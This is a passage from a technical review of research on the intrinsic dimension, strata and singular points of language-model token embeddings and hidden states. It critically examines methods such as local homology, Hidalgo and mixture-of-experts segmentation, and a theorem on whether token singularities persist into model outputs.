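The correlation of 0.424 is moderate, and with 100 words its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.57. It is also the highest that Jakubowski and colleagues found among the neighborhood sizes they tried. For WordNet, the correlation at the same neighborhood size is 0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They attribute this weaker result to WordNet's very fine distinctions and to a training text that covers many words poorly.

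Jakubowski and colleagues find no correlation with SemEval's count of meanings at ten neighbors, which they explain by saying that such neighborhoods are too small to capture several meanings. Yet the correlation with WordNet's count is highest at ten neighbors.

Frequent words tend to have more meanings, so the lack of correlation with frequency helps rule it out as an alternative explanation. But this check covers the whole vocabulary, so frequency could still matter among the 100 SemEval words, which provide the strongest result.

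The score is also a poor measure of the number of pieces. Suppose the directions from a word to its 50 neighbors form three tight clusters. The barcode then has two long bars and 47 very short ones, and their lengths add up to a small total. Fifty directions scattered evenly over a sphere give 49 bars of moderate length and a much larger total, although they all belong to one piece. The correlation may therefore mean that words with more meanings have more scattered neighbors, which does not require a singular point.

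Jakubowski and colleagues also attempted the SemEval task itself, sorting 8,915 passages by the sense of a target word. They clustered the target's neighbors and assigned each passage to the cluster that shared the most words with it. Their best version scored 0.0735 on the product of two standard accuracy measures, just below the 2010 winner's 0.0782. That version used 5,000 neighbors, about 4% of the vocabulary, so it gives little information about a word's immediate surroundings. In another version, using the polysemy score to choose the number of clusters raised the result only from 0.0567 to 0.0588.

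They acknowledge that their training text was small, that they used only degree 0, and that adding up the bars is crude. They also expect the effect to be weaker in models that give a word different vectors in different contexts, but they did not test any.

### Cost and sample size in high dimensions

The computation needed for local homology grows quickly with dimension. To recognize an ordinary point on a surface, a program has to find a loop, which requires triangles, and 50 neighbors form at most 19,600 of them. In ten dimensions, it needs simplices with 11 corners, and 50 neighbors can form 37 billion of those. Lim and colleagues put the worst-case complexity for $k$ neighbors in $d$ dimensions on the order of $k^{3d+3}$. For HADES it is $k^2 D$, where $D$ is the ambient dimension.

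Bendich and colleagues' 2007 algorithm uses a different complex, the Delaunay triangulation, which fills the space between the points with simplices. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, each of the largest simplices has 769 corners and therefore $2^{769}-1$ faces, counting itself. The algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the number of simplices. Slabeling avoids such complexes, but its running time grows as $n(\log n)^d$. For 50,257 points and dimensions up to 20, that is about $2 \times 10^{25}$ steps if we set the omitted constant to 1.

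Local homology needs enough neighbors to surround a point, and a faster computer would not supply them. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, a hole in degree $d-1$ requires at least $2d$ points, one at each end of $d$ perpendicular axes. Robinson and colleagues estimated a median dimension of 498 for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens, which would require at least 996 neighbors even in an ideal arrangement. Surrounding a point with scattered neighbors takes many more. For every direction to be within 45 degrees of a neighbor, there must be at least four neighbors in two dimensions, about 130 in ten and about 5,900 in twenty.

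The signal also weakens as dimension increases. Lim and colleagues sampled points from spheres of increasing dimension and found that the bar for the sphere's hole became shorter and began at a larger scale. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are nearly all about 1.41 apart, so the complex goes from almost no edges to almost every possible edge over a narrow range of scales, which leaves little room for a long bar.

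Counting only pieces, as Jakubowski and colleagues did, takes little computation in any dimension. But it detects only points whose removal splits their neighborhood, so it would miss the spine of a three-page book. Full local homology might be practical for most of Mistral 7B's tokens if their median estimated dimension of 5.6 is correct, but not if that figure reflects a cluster of unused tokens.

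## Dividing representations by local dimension

A test for singular points looks for places where strata meet. Another approach looks for the strata themselves by dividing the points into groups and assigning each group a dimension. On the lollipop, a singularity test should flag the join, while a division by dimension should label the sphere's points 2 and the stick's points 1. Neither result implies the other, as the earlier examples of two crossing lines and of a sphere with a separate circle showed.

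Ordinary clustering groups points that lie close together, whatever their dimension. Allegra, Facco and colleagues (2019), in *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension*, note that in most standard clustering benchmarks the clusters are dense regions of about the same dimension, so dividing the points by dimension would not find them. Points that share a dimension may also be too spread out to form a cluster.

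### How Hidalgo works

The method of Allegra and colleagues, Hidalgo (heterogeneous intrinsic dimension algorithm), uses TwoNN's ratio $\mu$ of the distances to a point's second and first neighbors. On a manifold of dimension $d$, this ratio follows a Pareto distribution with density $d\mu^{-(d+1)}$. If a share $p_k$ of the points lies on a manifold of dimension $d_k$, the ratios follow a mixture:

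$$P(\mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, d_k\, \mu^{-(d_k+1)}.$$

A single ratio is weak evidence of which group a point belongs to, because Pareto distributions with different exponents overlap heavily. If half the points have dimension 4 and half have dimension 9, a point with a ratio of exactly 1, the strongest possible evidence for dimension 9, still has only a 69% probability of belonging to that group. The best rule based on the ratio alone misassigns 35% of the points. For dimensions 4 and 5, it misassigns 46%, while random guessing would misassign 50%.

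Hidalgo therefore also assumes that neighbors usually belong to the same group. If $n_i$ of a point's $q$ nearest neighbors share its group, the model multiplies the likelihood by

$$\frac{\xi^{n_i}(1-\xi)^{q-n_i}}{Z},$$

where $\xi$ is above 0.5 and $Z$ is a normalizing factor that depends on the size of the group. Allegra and colleagues use $q=3$ and $\xi=0.8$. With two groups of equal size, three neighbors in the same group favor that group by 64 to 1, while a point's own ratio can favor dimension 9 over dimension 4 by at most 9 to 4. The neighbors mostly decide where a point goes, and the ratios of all the points in a group decide its dimension.

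The unknowns depend on one another, so Hidalgo estimates them by Gibbs sampling, which redraws each in turn while holding the others fixed:

1. Compute every point's ratio and list its nearest neighbors.
2. Give every point a random group label.
3. Draw a dimension for each group from a distribution with mean $(N_k+1)/(V_k+1)$, where $N_k$ is the number of points in the group and $V_k$ is the sum of the logarithms of their ratios.
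4. Draw the groups' shares of the points.
5. Draw a new label for each point, using its ratio, the shares and its neighbors' labels.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep only the last 10% of the draws.

Hidalgo assigns a point to a group if the probability that it belongs there exceeds 0.8, and otherwise treats the point as uncertain. In tests on artificial data, Allegra and colleagues ran the method for 100,000 rounds from each of ten random starts and kept the best run.

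The formula in step 3 comes from a prior on the dimension with mean 1. This hardly matters for large groups of low dimension, but a group of 1,000 points with a true dimension of 500 would get an estimate of about 334. Anyone applying Hidalgo to GPT-2's word tokens would need a different prior.

The user also has to choose the number of groups, $K$. Allegra and colleagues fit the model with one group, then two, and so on, until the average log-posterior (a score that combines the fit with the prior) stops improving. In *intRinsic*, Denti (2021) instead recommends treating $K$ as an upper limit, with a prior that leaves unneeded groups empty. Either way, two groups can end up with nearly the same dimension, because Hidalgo treats separate regions as separate manifolds.

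### Where Hidalgo succeeds and fails

Allegra and colleagues tested Hidalgo on artificial groups of 1,000 points each. They compared it with sparse manifold clustering and embedding (SMCE), which links neighboring points into a graph and divides the graph, and with a local method that estimates each point's dimension from 50 neighbors. The table shows how well each division matched the true groups, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

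| Data | Hidalgo | SMCE | Local estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Dimensions 4 and 9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Dimensions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, flat | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| The same dimensions, curved | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Folded and unfolded protein | 0.60 | 0 | 0.22 |

Hidalgo's score on the two-group data was below 0.001 without the neighborhood term. When the term was included, the log-posterior was highest at the correct number of groups in both five-group tests.

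These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Allegra and colleagues chose $q$ and $\xi$ using the same artificial datasets. The choice of $q$ matters a lot. Setting $q=2$ gave scores of at most about 0.4, and $q=10$ gave at most about 0.5 except in the simple two-group case. SMCE also had an advantage, since it received the true number of groups and the setting that gave it the best score.

When groups have similar dimensions, Hidalgo's estimates are too close together, such as 4.2 and 4.7 for true dimensions of 4 and 5. Hidalgo also swapped some points between the groups of dimensions 1 and 2. It has trouble where groups cross, because a point near the crossing has neighbors from both groups and the neighborhood term penalizes such mixtures. Hidalgo is therefore least reliable near the singular points of a stratified space.

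The ratios of nearby points aren't independent, because those points often share neighbors. When Allegra and colleagues kept only points with no first or second neighbor in common, less than a fifth of the data remained. The score for the five curved groups fell from 0.84 to 0.61, while the two-group scores stayed above 0.9.

On real data, they checked the groups against information Hidalgo had not used. They described 31,000 states of a simulated protein by 32 angles each and found groups of dimension 11.8, 12.9, 13.2 and 22.7. Most folded states were in the 22.7-dimensional group. In a brain scan with about 30,000 small regions, Hidalgo found groups of dimension 16.2 and 31.9, and nearly all the regions involved in the person's task were in the higher-dimensional group. For about 8,300 companies, the dimensions ran from 5.4 to 9.1 but correlated only weakly with credit quality (0.22). The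 protein result is the most convincing, because the groups closely match the known physical difference between folded and unfolded states.

Allegra and colleagues warn against using Hidalgo on discrete data, on data with tied distances, or where dimension varies continuously. Token embeddings could have all three problems. For example, the ratio is 1 at the Llemma tokens with many equally distant nearest neighbors, and Hidalgo would treat this as evidence of a very high dimension.

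### Unions of manifolds in images

Before the studies of language models, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) tested whether images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They expected, for example, that handwritten 8s would vary in more ways than 1s. Their hypothesis is a smaller departure from the manifold hypothesis than a stratified space with junctions.

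In their first test, Brown and colleagues used image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures through a continuous function. Such a function cannot turn a connected set of inputs into disconnected pieces. If images of different classes lie on separate pieces, training one generator per class should work better than training a single generator on all the images. Both approaches used the same amount of computation. As a control, Brown and colleagues also trained separate generators on random groups of images. The table shows a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better.

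| Dataset | Single generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Three of the five datasets clearly support the hypothesis. On SVHN, the random groups did best, although the scores for the other two approaches varied widely between runs. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to having too few images per class. The three positive results don't prove that the classes are disconnected, since a generator may also do better on a class because its images are more alike.

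They then estimated a dimension for each class using the maximum likelihood method. The estimates varied widely in every dataset except SVHN, and by more than random subsampling could explain. But basing each generator's number of inputs on the estimated dimension worked no better than giving them all the same number, except on artificial data with a very large difference in dimension.

The artificial data also show how inaccurate the estimates can be. Brown and colleagues used an existing generator to make pictures of golden retrievers from 120 random numbers, and the estimated dimension was 22. When they let only one number vary, the true dimension was at most 1, but the estimate was 3.

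### Li and Sarwate's mixture of experts

In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) used a mixture of experts, a set of small models and a gate that combines their outputs, to look for strata in language models' last-layer hidden states, which they call "embeddings". They took 500 texts from each of six sources: IMDB film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, Amazon product reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), tweets and AG News articles. They focused on RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and also reported results for BERT and GPT-3.

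Each of the seven experts has a dictionary of 32 vectors, known as atoms, and approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of some of them. The experts differ in their sparsity level, the number of atoms they may use at once: 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32. The gate compares the hidden state with a learned key for each expert and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1. If $f_e$ is the output of expert $e$ and $w_e$ is its weight, the reconstruction is

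$$\hat z = \sum_{e=1}^{7} w_e(z)\, f_e(z).$$

Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five in advance. They don't explain how they got five strata from the weights of seven experts. They measured a stratum's dimension by counting the PCA directions needed to explain 75% of its variance. They also averaged the experts' sparsity levels within each stratum, using the gate's weights.

| Model | Dimensions of the five strata | Average atoms in the same strata |
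|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 15, 11, 10, 13, 5 | 20.7, 20.2, 19.7, 20.5, 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, 16, 4, 16, 13 | 18.4, 18.6, 11.7, 19.1, 17.1 |
| DeepSeek distillation | 4, 9, 3, 12, 8 | 21.0, 17.0, 21.3, 20.4, 22.9 |

Texts from similar sources tended to share a stratum, and the separation was clearer in the two larger models. Those models also concentrated their weights on fewer experts than RoBERTa did. Li and Sarwate concluded that the hidden states form strata with different dimensions.

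The expert weights only weakly support this conclusion. The seven sparsity levels average 20, so a gate that ignored its input and weighted all experts equally would give 20 atoms for every stratum. RoBERTa's values are all within 0.7 of 20. In the DeepSeek model, the stratum of dimension 9 uses fewer atoms than the strata of dimensions 3 and 4, so the two measures of complexity order these strata differently. If two experts have the same dictionary, one that may use 32 atoms can reproduce anything that one limited to 8 can. Li and Sarwate describe no penalty for using extra atoms, so training does little to favor the smallest expert that suffices.

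The PCA dimensions vary more, but they describe the spread of a whole stratum, not the neighborhood of a point. If a stratum contains two distant clumps, the direction between them can account for 75% of the variance. The PCA dimension is then 1, even if the points within each clump vary in many directions. A curved one-dimensional stratum can need many directions to account for the same share of the variance.

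The choice of texts also makes some division likely. News articles, tweets and product reviews differ in length, vocabulary and style, so their hidden states could form separate clusters even if they all lie on a single manifold. Li and Sarwate's definition of a stratified space includes a form of the frontier condition, which restricts how strata may meet, but they didn't test whether their strata meet.

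### Local dimension and related words

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* doesn't divide tokens into groups, but it examines which tokens have low local dimension. As described earlier, it counts the PCA directions that explain 95% of the variance among a token's neighbors. These are some of its values for GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions:

| Token | Local dimension | Some of its nearest neighbors |
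|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| 450 | 531 | 550, 850, 460, 475 |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Chevrolet |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces, acist |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, Sov |

The method estimated a dimension of 611 for random Gaussian points, which have no structure, and these estimates range from 17% below that figure to 4% above it. They also depend heavily on the number of neighbors. With 100 neighbors, most of the estimated dimensions were between 60 and 85. The paper treats only the relative values as meaningful.

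To test whether local dimension is linked to meaning, the paper measured how closely each token's 50 nearest neighbors were related to it in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. The table gives the rank correlation between this coherence and local dimension for 500 random tokens.

| Model | 100 neighbors | 500 neighbors | 1,000 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.56 |
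| Llama 3 3B | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In GPT-2, tokens with related neighbors clearly tend to have lower dimensions. The link is weaker in Llama 3 and absent or slightly reversed in Gemma 2. The paper suggests that Gemma's many emojis, special tokens and non-English tokens are a poor fit for ConceptNet, but it does not repeat the test on Gemma's English words alone.

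Local dimensions were also similar across models of different sizes in two of the three families compared. For the same 500 tokens, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.96 among four GPT-2 models and 0.50 to 0.99 among the input embeddings of five Llama 3 models. Among three Gemma 2 models, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.52. Estimation error alone would not produce the high correlations in GPT-2 and Llama 3, so something about the tokens or the training data must affect the tokens' neighborhoods similarly across models.

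That something could be word frequency, since models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. In GPT-2 Medium, several of the tokens with the highest dimensions have odd fragments such as "mathemat" as neighbors. Comparing tokens of similar frequency would show whether related neighbors have an effect apart from frequency.

The low values for numbers agree with the findings of Robinson and colleagues, who used a different method on a smaller GPT-2, but the magnitudes are very different. Their median for numeric tokens was 15.8, while "56" has a dimension of 508 here. A range of values also doesn't imply separate groups. The dimensions could vary smoothly across the vocabulary, and then any boundary between "low" and "high" would be arbitrary.

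### Checking that the groups are real

A mixture model returns as many groups as the user allows, whether or not the data contain any. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Using more regions produced a higher share of narrow ones, some centered on a single word. These regions can be useful descriptions of the data even if they are not strata.

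Groups can also differ in estimated dimension only because of how we chose them. Suppose all the points lie on one 20-dimensional manifold, and we split them at the median ratio. The maximum likelihood estimates are then about 65 for the group with lower ratios and 12 for the group with higher ratios.

The simplest baseline is a fit with a single group. Allegra and colleagues included one by starting from $K=1$, and Brown and colleagues did so by training a single generator. Li and Sarwate report no one-expert baseline, so we can't tell whether seven experts describe the hidden states better than one dictionary of comparable size.

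If several groups fit better, the improvement should also hold for data not used in the fit. Neither Allegra and colleagues nor Li and Sarwate report such a check. We can collect more text to test hidden states, but for a complete vocabulary we can set aside a tenth of the tokens, or use different neighbors for sorting and for estimating dimension. In the 20-dimensional example, the distance to the third neighbor divided by the distance to the second is independent of the ratio used for sorting. Estimating dimension from this new ratio would give about 20 for both groups.

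Shuffled data can provide a further check, but its value depends on what we shuffle. Brown and colleagues shuffled the class labels, which suits groups that people defined in advance. That test is too easy to pass for groups that an algorithm found, because random groups would all resemble the whole dataset. Shuffling each coordinate separately among the tokens also makes the test too easy, since it destroys all clusters, including those with the same dimension. Li and Sarwate report no shuffled control. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* used random vectors, which are a useful baseline for its estimates but do not test for groups.

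Even groups that pass these checks may not have the dimensions assigned to them. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that a network layer cannot raise the true dimension of its input if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, even when the data lie on several manifolds. Yet when they estimated dimensions for separate classes of images in a vision network, the estimates rose from layer to layer. The theorem is about dimension in the limit of infinitely small neighborhoods, and dimension measured at a fixed radius can still rise. For example, a layer that widens a thin strip can make it look two-dimensional at a radius where it previously looked like a line.

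The most direct test would compare a model that gives every region the same dimension with one that lets the dimension vary. Shafran and colleagues model each region as a Gaussian with ten main directions, plus noise. We could fit this model to token embeddings, then fit a second version with the same number of regions and the same total number of main directions, but let the number vary between regions. If the second version predicts held-out tokens better, we could simulate data from the first, which would have the same clusters and uneven density but equal dimensions, and repeat the comparison. A much larger improvement on the real tokens than on the simulated ones would be evidence that dimension varies between regions.

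## Whether singular points persist in hidden states and outputs

If the token embeddings have singular points, a model's later layers could remove them or carry them through to the output. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot reliably remove them. They predict that a prompt containing a flagged token will get less stable answers than an equivalent prompt without one.

### The argument from context

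Let $T$ be the space that the tokens come from. A sequence of $w$ separately embedded tokens is a point in the product $T^w$, with one copy of $T$ per position. An early version of the 2025 paper by Robinson and colleagues used the lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then $Y$ is a manifold too. Taking $X = T^{w-1}$ and $Y = T$ shows that if $T$ is not a manifold, then $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ cannot both be manifolds. So even if sequences of some length formed a manifold, the space of sequences one token longer would have singular points.

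The lemma is false for topological manifolds. In the 1950s, the mathematician R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space, which is not a manifold even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The final version of the paper omits the lemma.

The conclusion still holds for many singular points, including most of the earlier examples, because the ranks of local homology multiply in a product. The crossing of two lines has rank 3 in degree 1, so the corresponding point in a product of $w$ such crossings has rank $3^w$ in degree $w$, whereas an ordinary point would have rank 1. The join of the lollipop and the spine of the three-page book also stay singular in every product. The dogbone space is an exception because its singular points have the same local homology as ordinary points.

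However, $T^w$ contains every possible sequence of tokens, and people write only some of them. Suppose that words about animals lie on one line and words about spies on another, and that the lines cross at "mole". Suppose also that a context token before each word gives the subject, animals or spies. The product contains two complete crosses, one for each subject. If each word appears only with its own subject, real text uses just one line from each cross. These two lines don't meet, and "mole" is an ordinary point on both. The sequences the model receives can therefore form a smooth space even if the tokens do not.

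### Theorem 2

The product $T^w$ describes the model's input before any layer has processed it. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper concerns the output. It assumes that $T$ lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, which the paper calls the bounding manifold. The model has a context window of $w$ tokens and vectors with $\ell$ entries, and we collect $m$ output tokens. If

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

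then, according to the theorem, a generic transformer gives a topological embedding of $T^w$ into the outputs. A topological embedding is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, so it turns a crossing into another crossing.

The lower limit on $m$ comes from counting dimensions. Two sequences are specified by $2wd$ coordinates, and their outputs coincide only if $m\ell$ numbers agree. If there are more conditions than coordinates, a slight change to the function usually removes any coincidence. For the same reason, a small shift can separate two strands of a curve that touch in three-dimensional space, but not two strands that cross in a plane.

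The upper limit exists because each output token in the formal model pushes the oldest token out of the window, so nothing remains of the original prompt after $w$ steps.

Robinson and colleagues took $d$ from their median estimates of local dimension:

| Model | $\ell$ | $w$ | $d$, smaller radii | Tokens needed | $d$, larger radii | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 | 14 | 38 |
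| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

For Mistral 7B at smaller radii, $2wd/\ell$ is 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 and Llemma do not meet the condition at smaller radii because they would need more output tokens than their context windows hold. At larger radii, all four models meet it.

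The required number of tokens grows in proportion to the window, so whether a model can meet the condition depends almost entirely on whether $2d$ is less than $\ell$. GPT-2 narrowly fails because its median $d$ is 389 and the limit is 384.

The theorem's count of output tokens also assumes at least $\ell$ numbers at each position, such as the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The text of a single 97-token answer from Mistral would not provide these numbers.

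### The choice of dimension

The bounding manifold has to contain the whole token space, but a median describes only a typical token. The upper quartiles for Mistral and Pythia are 220 and 235, which raise the required numbers to 441 and 471. Both still fit in the window, but an upper quartile isn't an upper bound either, since about a quarter of tokens exceed it.

Even the highest local dimension may be below $d$, and estimates at singular points can be far below it. For example, if 100 lines cross at one point in independent directions, no stratum has a dimension above 1. But a smooth manifold that contains all the lines needs at least 100 dimensions, because its tangent space at the crossing must include every direction.

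For Llemma, whether the condition of Theorem 2 can be met depends on which value of $d$ is used. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) took Llemma's strata to have dimension 14 or less and inferred that $d$ is at most 28. With $d=28$, Llemma meets the condition at 57 output tokens. With the later paper's small-radius value of 4,096, no number of tokens is enough.

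Theorem 2 applies to singular points only if the token space is continuous, rather than just the finite set of actual tokens. A smooth curve can pass through all the tokens in that finite set, so $d=1$ and GPT-2 needs just three output tokens. But a topological embedding of a finite set is just a one-to-one map, so the theorem would then imply only that different prompts give different outputs, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for hidden states.

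### From one token to a full window

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on an earlier theorem by Robinson and colleagues about prompts in which only the last token varies. The 2025 paper says that enlarging the bounding manifold easily extends that theorem to prompts in which every token varies. This step fails for a full window.

Suppose two windows differ only in their oldest token and give the same first output vector. The model then drops the oldest token and adds the output, which makes the windows identical. All later outputs are also the same, so collecting more of them cannot distinguish the original prompts.

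The conditions of Theorem 2 allow two different prompts to have the same output. Let the tokens form a closed loop in three-dimensional space, so that $d=1$ and $\ell=3$, and let $w=m=3$. The condition holds because $2wd/\ell = 2$. If we fix the two newer tokens and vary the oldest, the first output traces a closed loop in three dimensions. Varying one of the newer tokens moves this loop, and one strand of it can pass through another. When the strands meet, two different prompts have the same output. A slight change to the function changes when they meet but doesn't prevent it, so restricting the theorem to generic functions doesn't exclude such cases.

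This problem doesn't arise if the window has room for the output, because the oldest token then stays in the window. It also doesn't affect the original theorem, in which the varying token is the last to leave the window. A corrected version of Theorem 2 might therefore hold for prompts shorter than the window, but it would need its own proof.

### Generic functions and trained weights

In these theorems, "generic" means that the result holds for a residual set of functions, a set that contains the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. Such a set comes arbitrarily close to every smooth function but can still have probability zero, so a generic result need not hold almost surely.

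The theorems also describe generic functions in the space of all smooth functions. Transformers of a given design are a very small part of that space, so all of them can fall outside the residual set. For example, a model that averages its input vectors and ignores their positions gives the same output when the prompt is reordered, so no choice of weights can make it embed sequences. GPT-2 does use positions, so this example doesn't apply to it, but it shows that a property of generic functions may not hold for a particular architecture.

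Training is a further complication because it selects weights that help predict the next token, and it might compress directions that don't help almost to nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues dealt with both problems, but only for individual texts. A comparable proof for a continuous token space would have to show that the layers map any two distinct points in it to different points, including vectors that correspond to no token.

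On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues also cite Theorem 2 to support the claim that neither longer context nor fine-tuning resolves the irregularities. But the theorem assumes a fixed token space $T$, and fine-tuning can change $T$ by changing the embedding matrix.

### Topology and instability

Singular points that persist in the output don't necessarily make answers unstable. A topological embedding can stretch or shrink distances by any amount. A function that leaves two crossing lines unchanged preserves the singular point where they cross, but its output changes no faster than its input. The output can also be very sensitive without a singular point, as when a function multiplies every position on a single line by 1,000.

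The response to a small change $\delta$ in a token's vector $x$ is approximately

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the model's derivatives at $x$. This matrix depends on the model's weights and the rest of the prompt. It does not depend directly on where the other tokens are, so a token at a crossing can have small derivatives and a token on a smooth sheet can have large ones. Training could still create a connection. For instance, it might leave the model poorly adapted to regions with few tokens, which might also look irregular.

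Robinson and colleagues extend the prediction to tokens in regions of high curvature, where interpolation and extrapolation are numerically unstable. That instability is a problem for someone fitting a surface to the tokens, but a transformer does not fit such a surface when it answers a prompt. Theorem 2 also does not imply that high curvature persists in the output, because topological embeddings need not preserve curvature.

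They also expect highly variable answers when someone repeats the same query. A repeated prompt gives the model the same input vectors, and therefore the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. The answers vary because the program draws tokens at random from those probabilities. A flagged token could increase this variation only if it made the probabilities more evenly spread, and neither a singular point nor high curvature implies that.

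### Recovering token geometry from answers

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the geometry of Llemma's tokens is visible in its answers. They cleared the context before each query, prompted the model with a single token and recorded probabilities from the response. Repeating this for all 32,016 tokens gave each one new coordinates based only on the model's output. If the theorem holds, these coordinates preserve the topology of the token space but not its distances.

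They tried three kinds of measurement:

- the three highest probabilities at each of 30 response positions, without recording which tokens they belonged to
- the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens, combined over a 30-token response
- the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens at the first response position.

The first option gives 90 numbers per token. The theorem requires more than $2d$, so 90 is enough if $d$ is 28 ($2d = 56$) but far too few if $d$ is 4,096.

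Homeomorphism, the exact topological match that the theorem guarantees, is extremely hard to check, so they compared only local dimension. They first tested 100 random tokens and 100 tokens whose estimated dimension was known to be below 5. All three options reproduced the difference between the groups, although the estimates were biased and more variable than those from the embeddings. They then applied the first option to the whole vocabulary. Most estimates were close to the larger-radius dimension in the embedding matrix, with a median of about 10.

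This is good evidence that the embeddings' geometry affects the answers, but it doesn't show that singular points persist. Robinson and colleagues had interpreted corners in the original embeddings' volume-versus-radius curves as signs of strata. The curves from the answers didn't clearly show strata and gave only one dimension for each token. The researchers suggest that the higher, small-radius dimension is mostly noise and has little effect on the responses. If so, the small-radius estimates are a poor choice for $d$ in Theorem 2.

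The match for low-dimensional tokens may arise simply because some of them are unused byte codes with nearly identical embeddings. Any continuous model gives nearly identical responses to nearly identical inputs, so these tokens would also cluster in the new coordinates. Robinson and colleagues suggest that their procedure may be finding glitch tokens. For example, the single-byte prompt "0xC6" produced a long string of zeros after an initial 1.

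Sampling error could also affect the estimates. To measure its effect, one could run the same single-token query many times, compute a separate set of coordinates from each batch of runs, and estimate the dimension of the resulting set of points. Without sampling error, these points would all coincide.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that tokens near each other produce similar responses. That describes stability, so the experiment does not support the later prediction of instability near flagged tokens.

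### Local dimension in hidden states

Direct measurements show that the local dimension of hidden states varies too. *Less is More* sampled 60,000 last-layer hidden states from 7,000 sequences in each of several datasets, using RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words. Dimension estimates from 128 neighbors varied widely within every dataset.

Some of this spread is sampling error. If the distance ratios were independent, 128 of them would give TwoNN a standard error of about 9%, or 0.9 for a true dimension of 10. Word frequency could add to the spread. A common word such as "the" occurs thousands of times in the sample, so many of its hidden states may have only other instances of "the" as neighbors, while a rare word's neighbors must include other words. Comparing the same number of instances of each word would reduce this difference.

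Fine-tuning changed the dimension estimates mainly on text like the fine-tuning data. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels, the mean local dimension on held-out MultiWOZ text fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia, the differences were only 0.08 and 0.10. The test texts did not change, so the estimated dimension of hidden states depends on the weights as well as on the tokens.

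Local dimension also changed as models learned:

- A small transformer learned addition modulo 197. In runs that eventually generalized to new sums, the mean local dimension on the training data rose and then fell, and the fall began at about the same time as accuracy on new sums improved. In runs that only memorized the training sums, the dimension rose and stayed high.
- A model that classified emotions in conversations started with a mean local dimension of 9.94. This fell to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted.
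- In a model that tracked what users wanted during a conversation, the mean local dimension leveled off after about 25,000 batches, when accuracy on held-out data also stopped improving.

*Less is More* treats these values as relative because they depend on the sample and the number of neighbors. The values are also averages over many tokens, so they can't show whether an individual token's singular point persists.

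The point cloud can also come from a single long prompt instead of hidden states pooled across a whole dataset. In this setting, prompts with higher prediction loss tend to have higher-dimensional hidden states. This correlation does not show that an irregular token causes bad predictions, because a prompt that is hard to predict might raise both the loss and the dimension.

The game-playing transformer that Curry and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern. Its local dimension was low while the agent followed a settled course and tended to rise as the agent approached a goal, such as a coin. More outcomes may be possible as the agent nears a goal, so the nearby observations may be more varied. This would raise the estimated dimension whether or not the agent's path passed near a singular point.

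Researchers could test persistence directly by placing each flagged token and a comparable unflagged one in many texts, then running a singularity test on their hidden states at every layer. They should include a test other than neighbor counting, because uneven density could affect the embeddings and the hidden states in the same way. If the flagged tokens remained unusual only in the first few layers, later layers would have removed the irregularity or made it too small to detect.

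### Testing the instability prediction

Robinson and colleagues report no experiment comparing answers to prompts with and without flagged tokens, and leave this to future work. They cite studies in which small changes to wording or layout altered a model's answers. Those studies show that models can be sensitive to prompts, but linking this to flagged tokens would require evidence that models are more sensitive to those tokens than to others. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* nevertheless states as fact that a language model is unstable near singular points and that this leads to incoherent reasoning.

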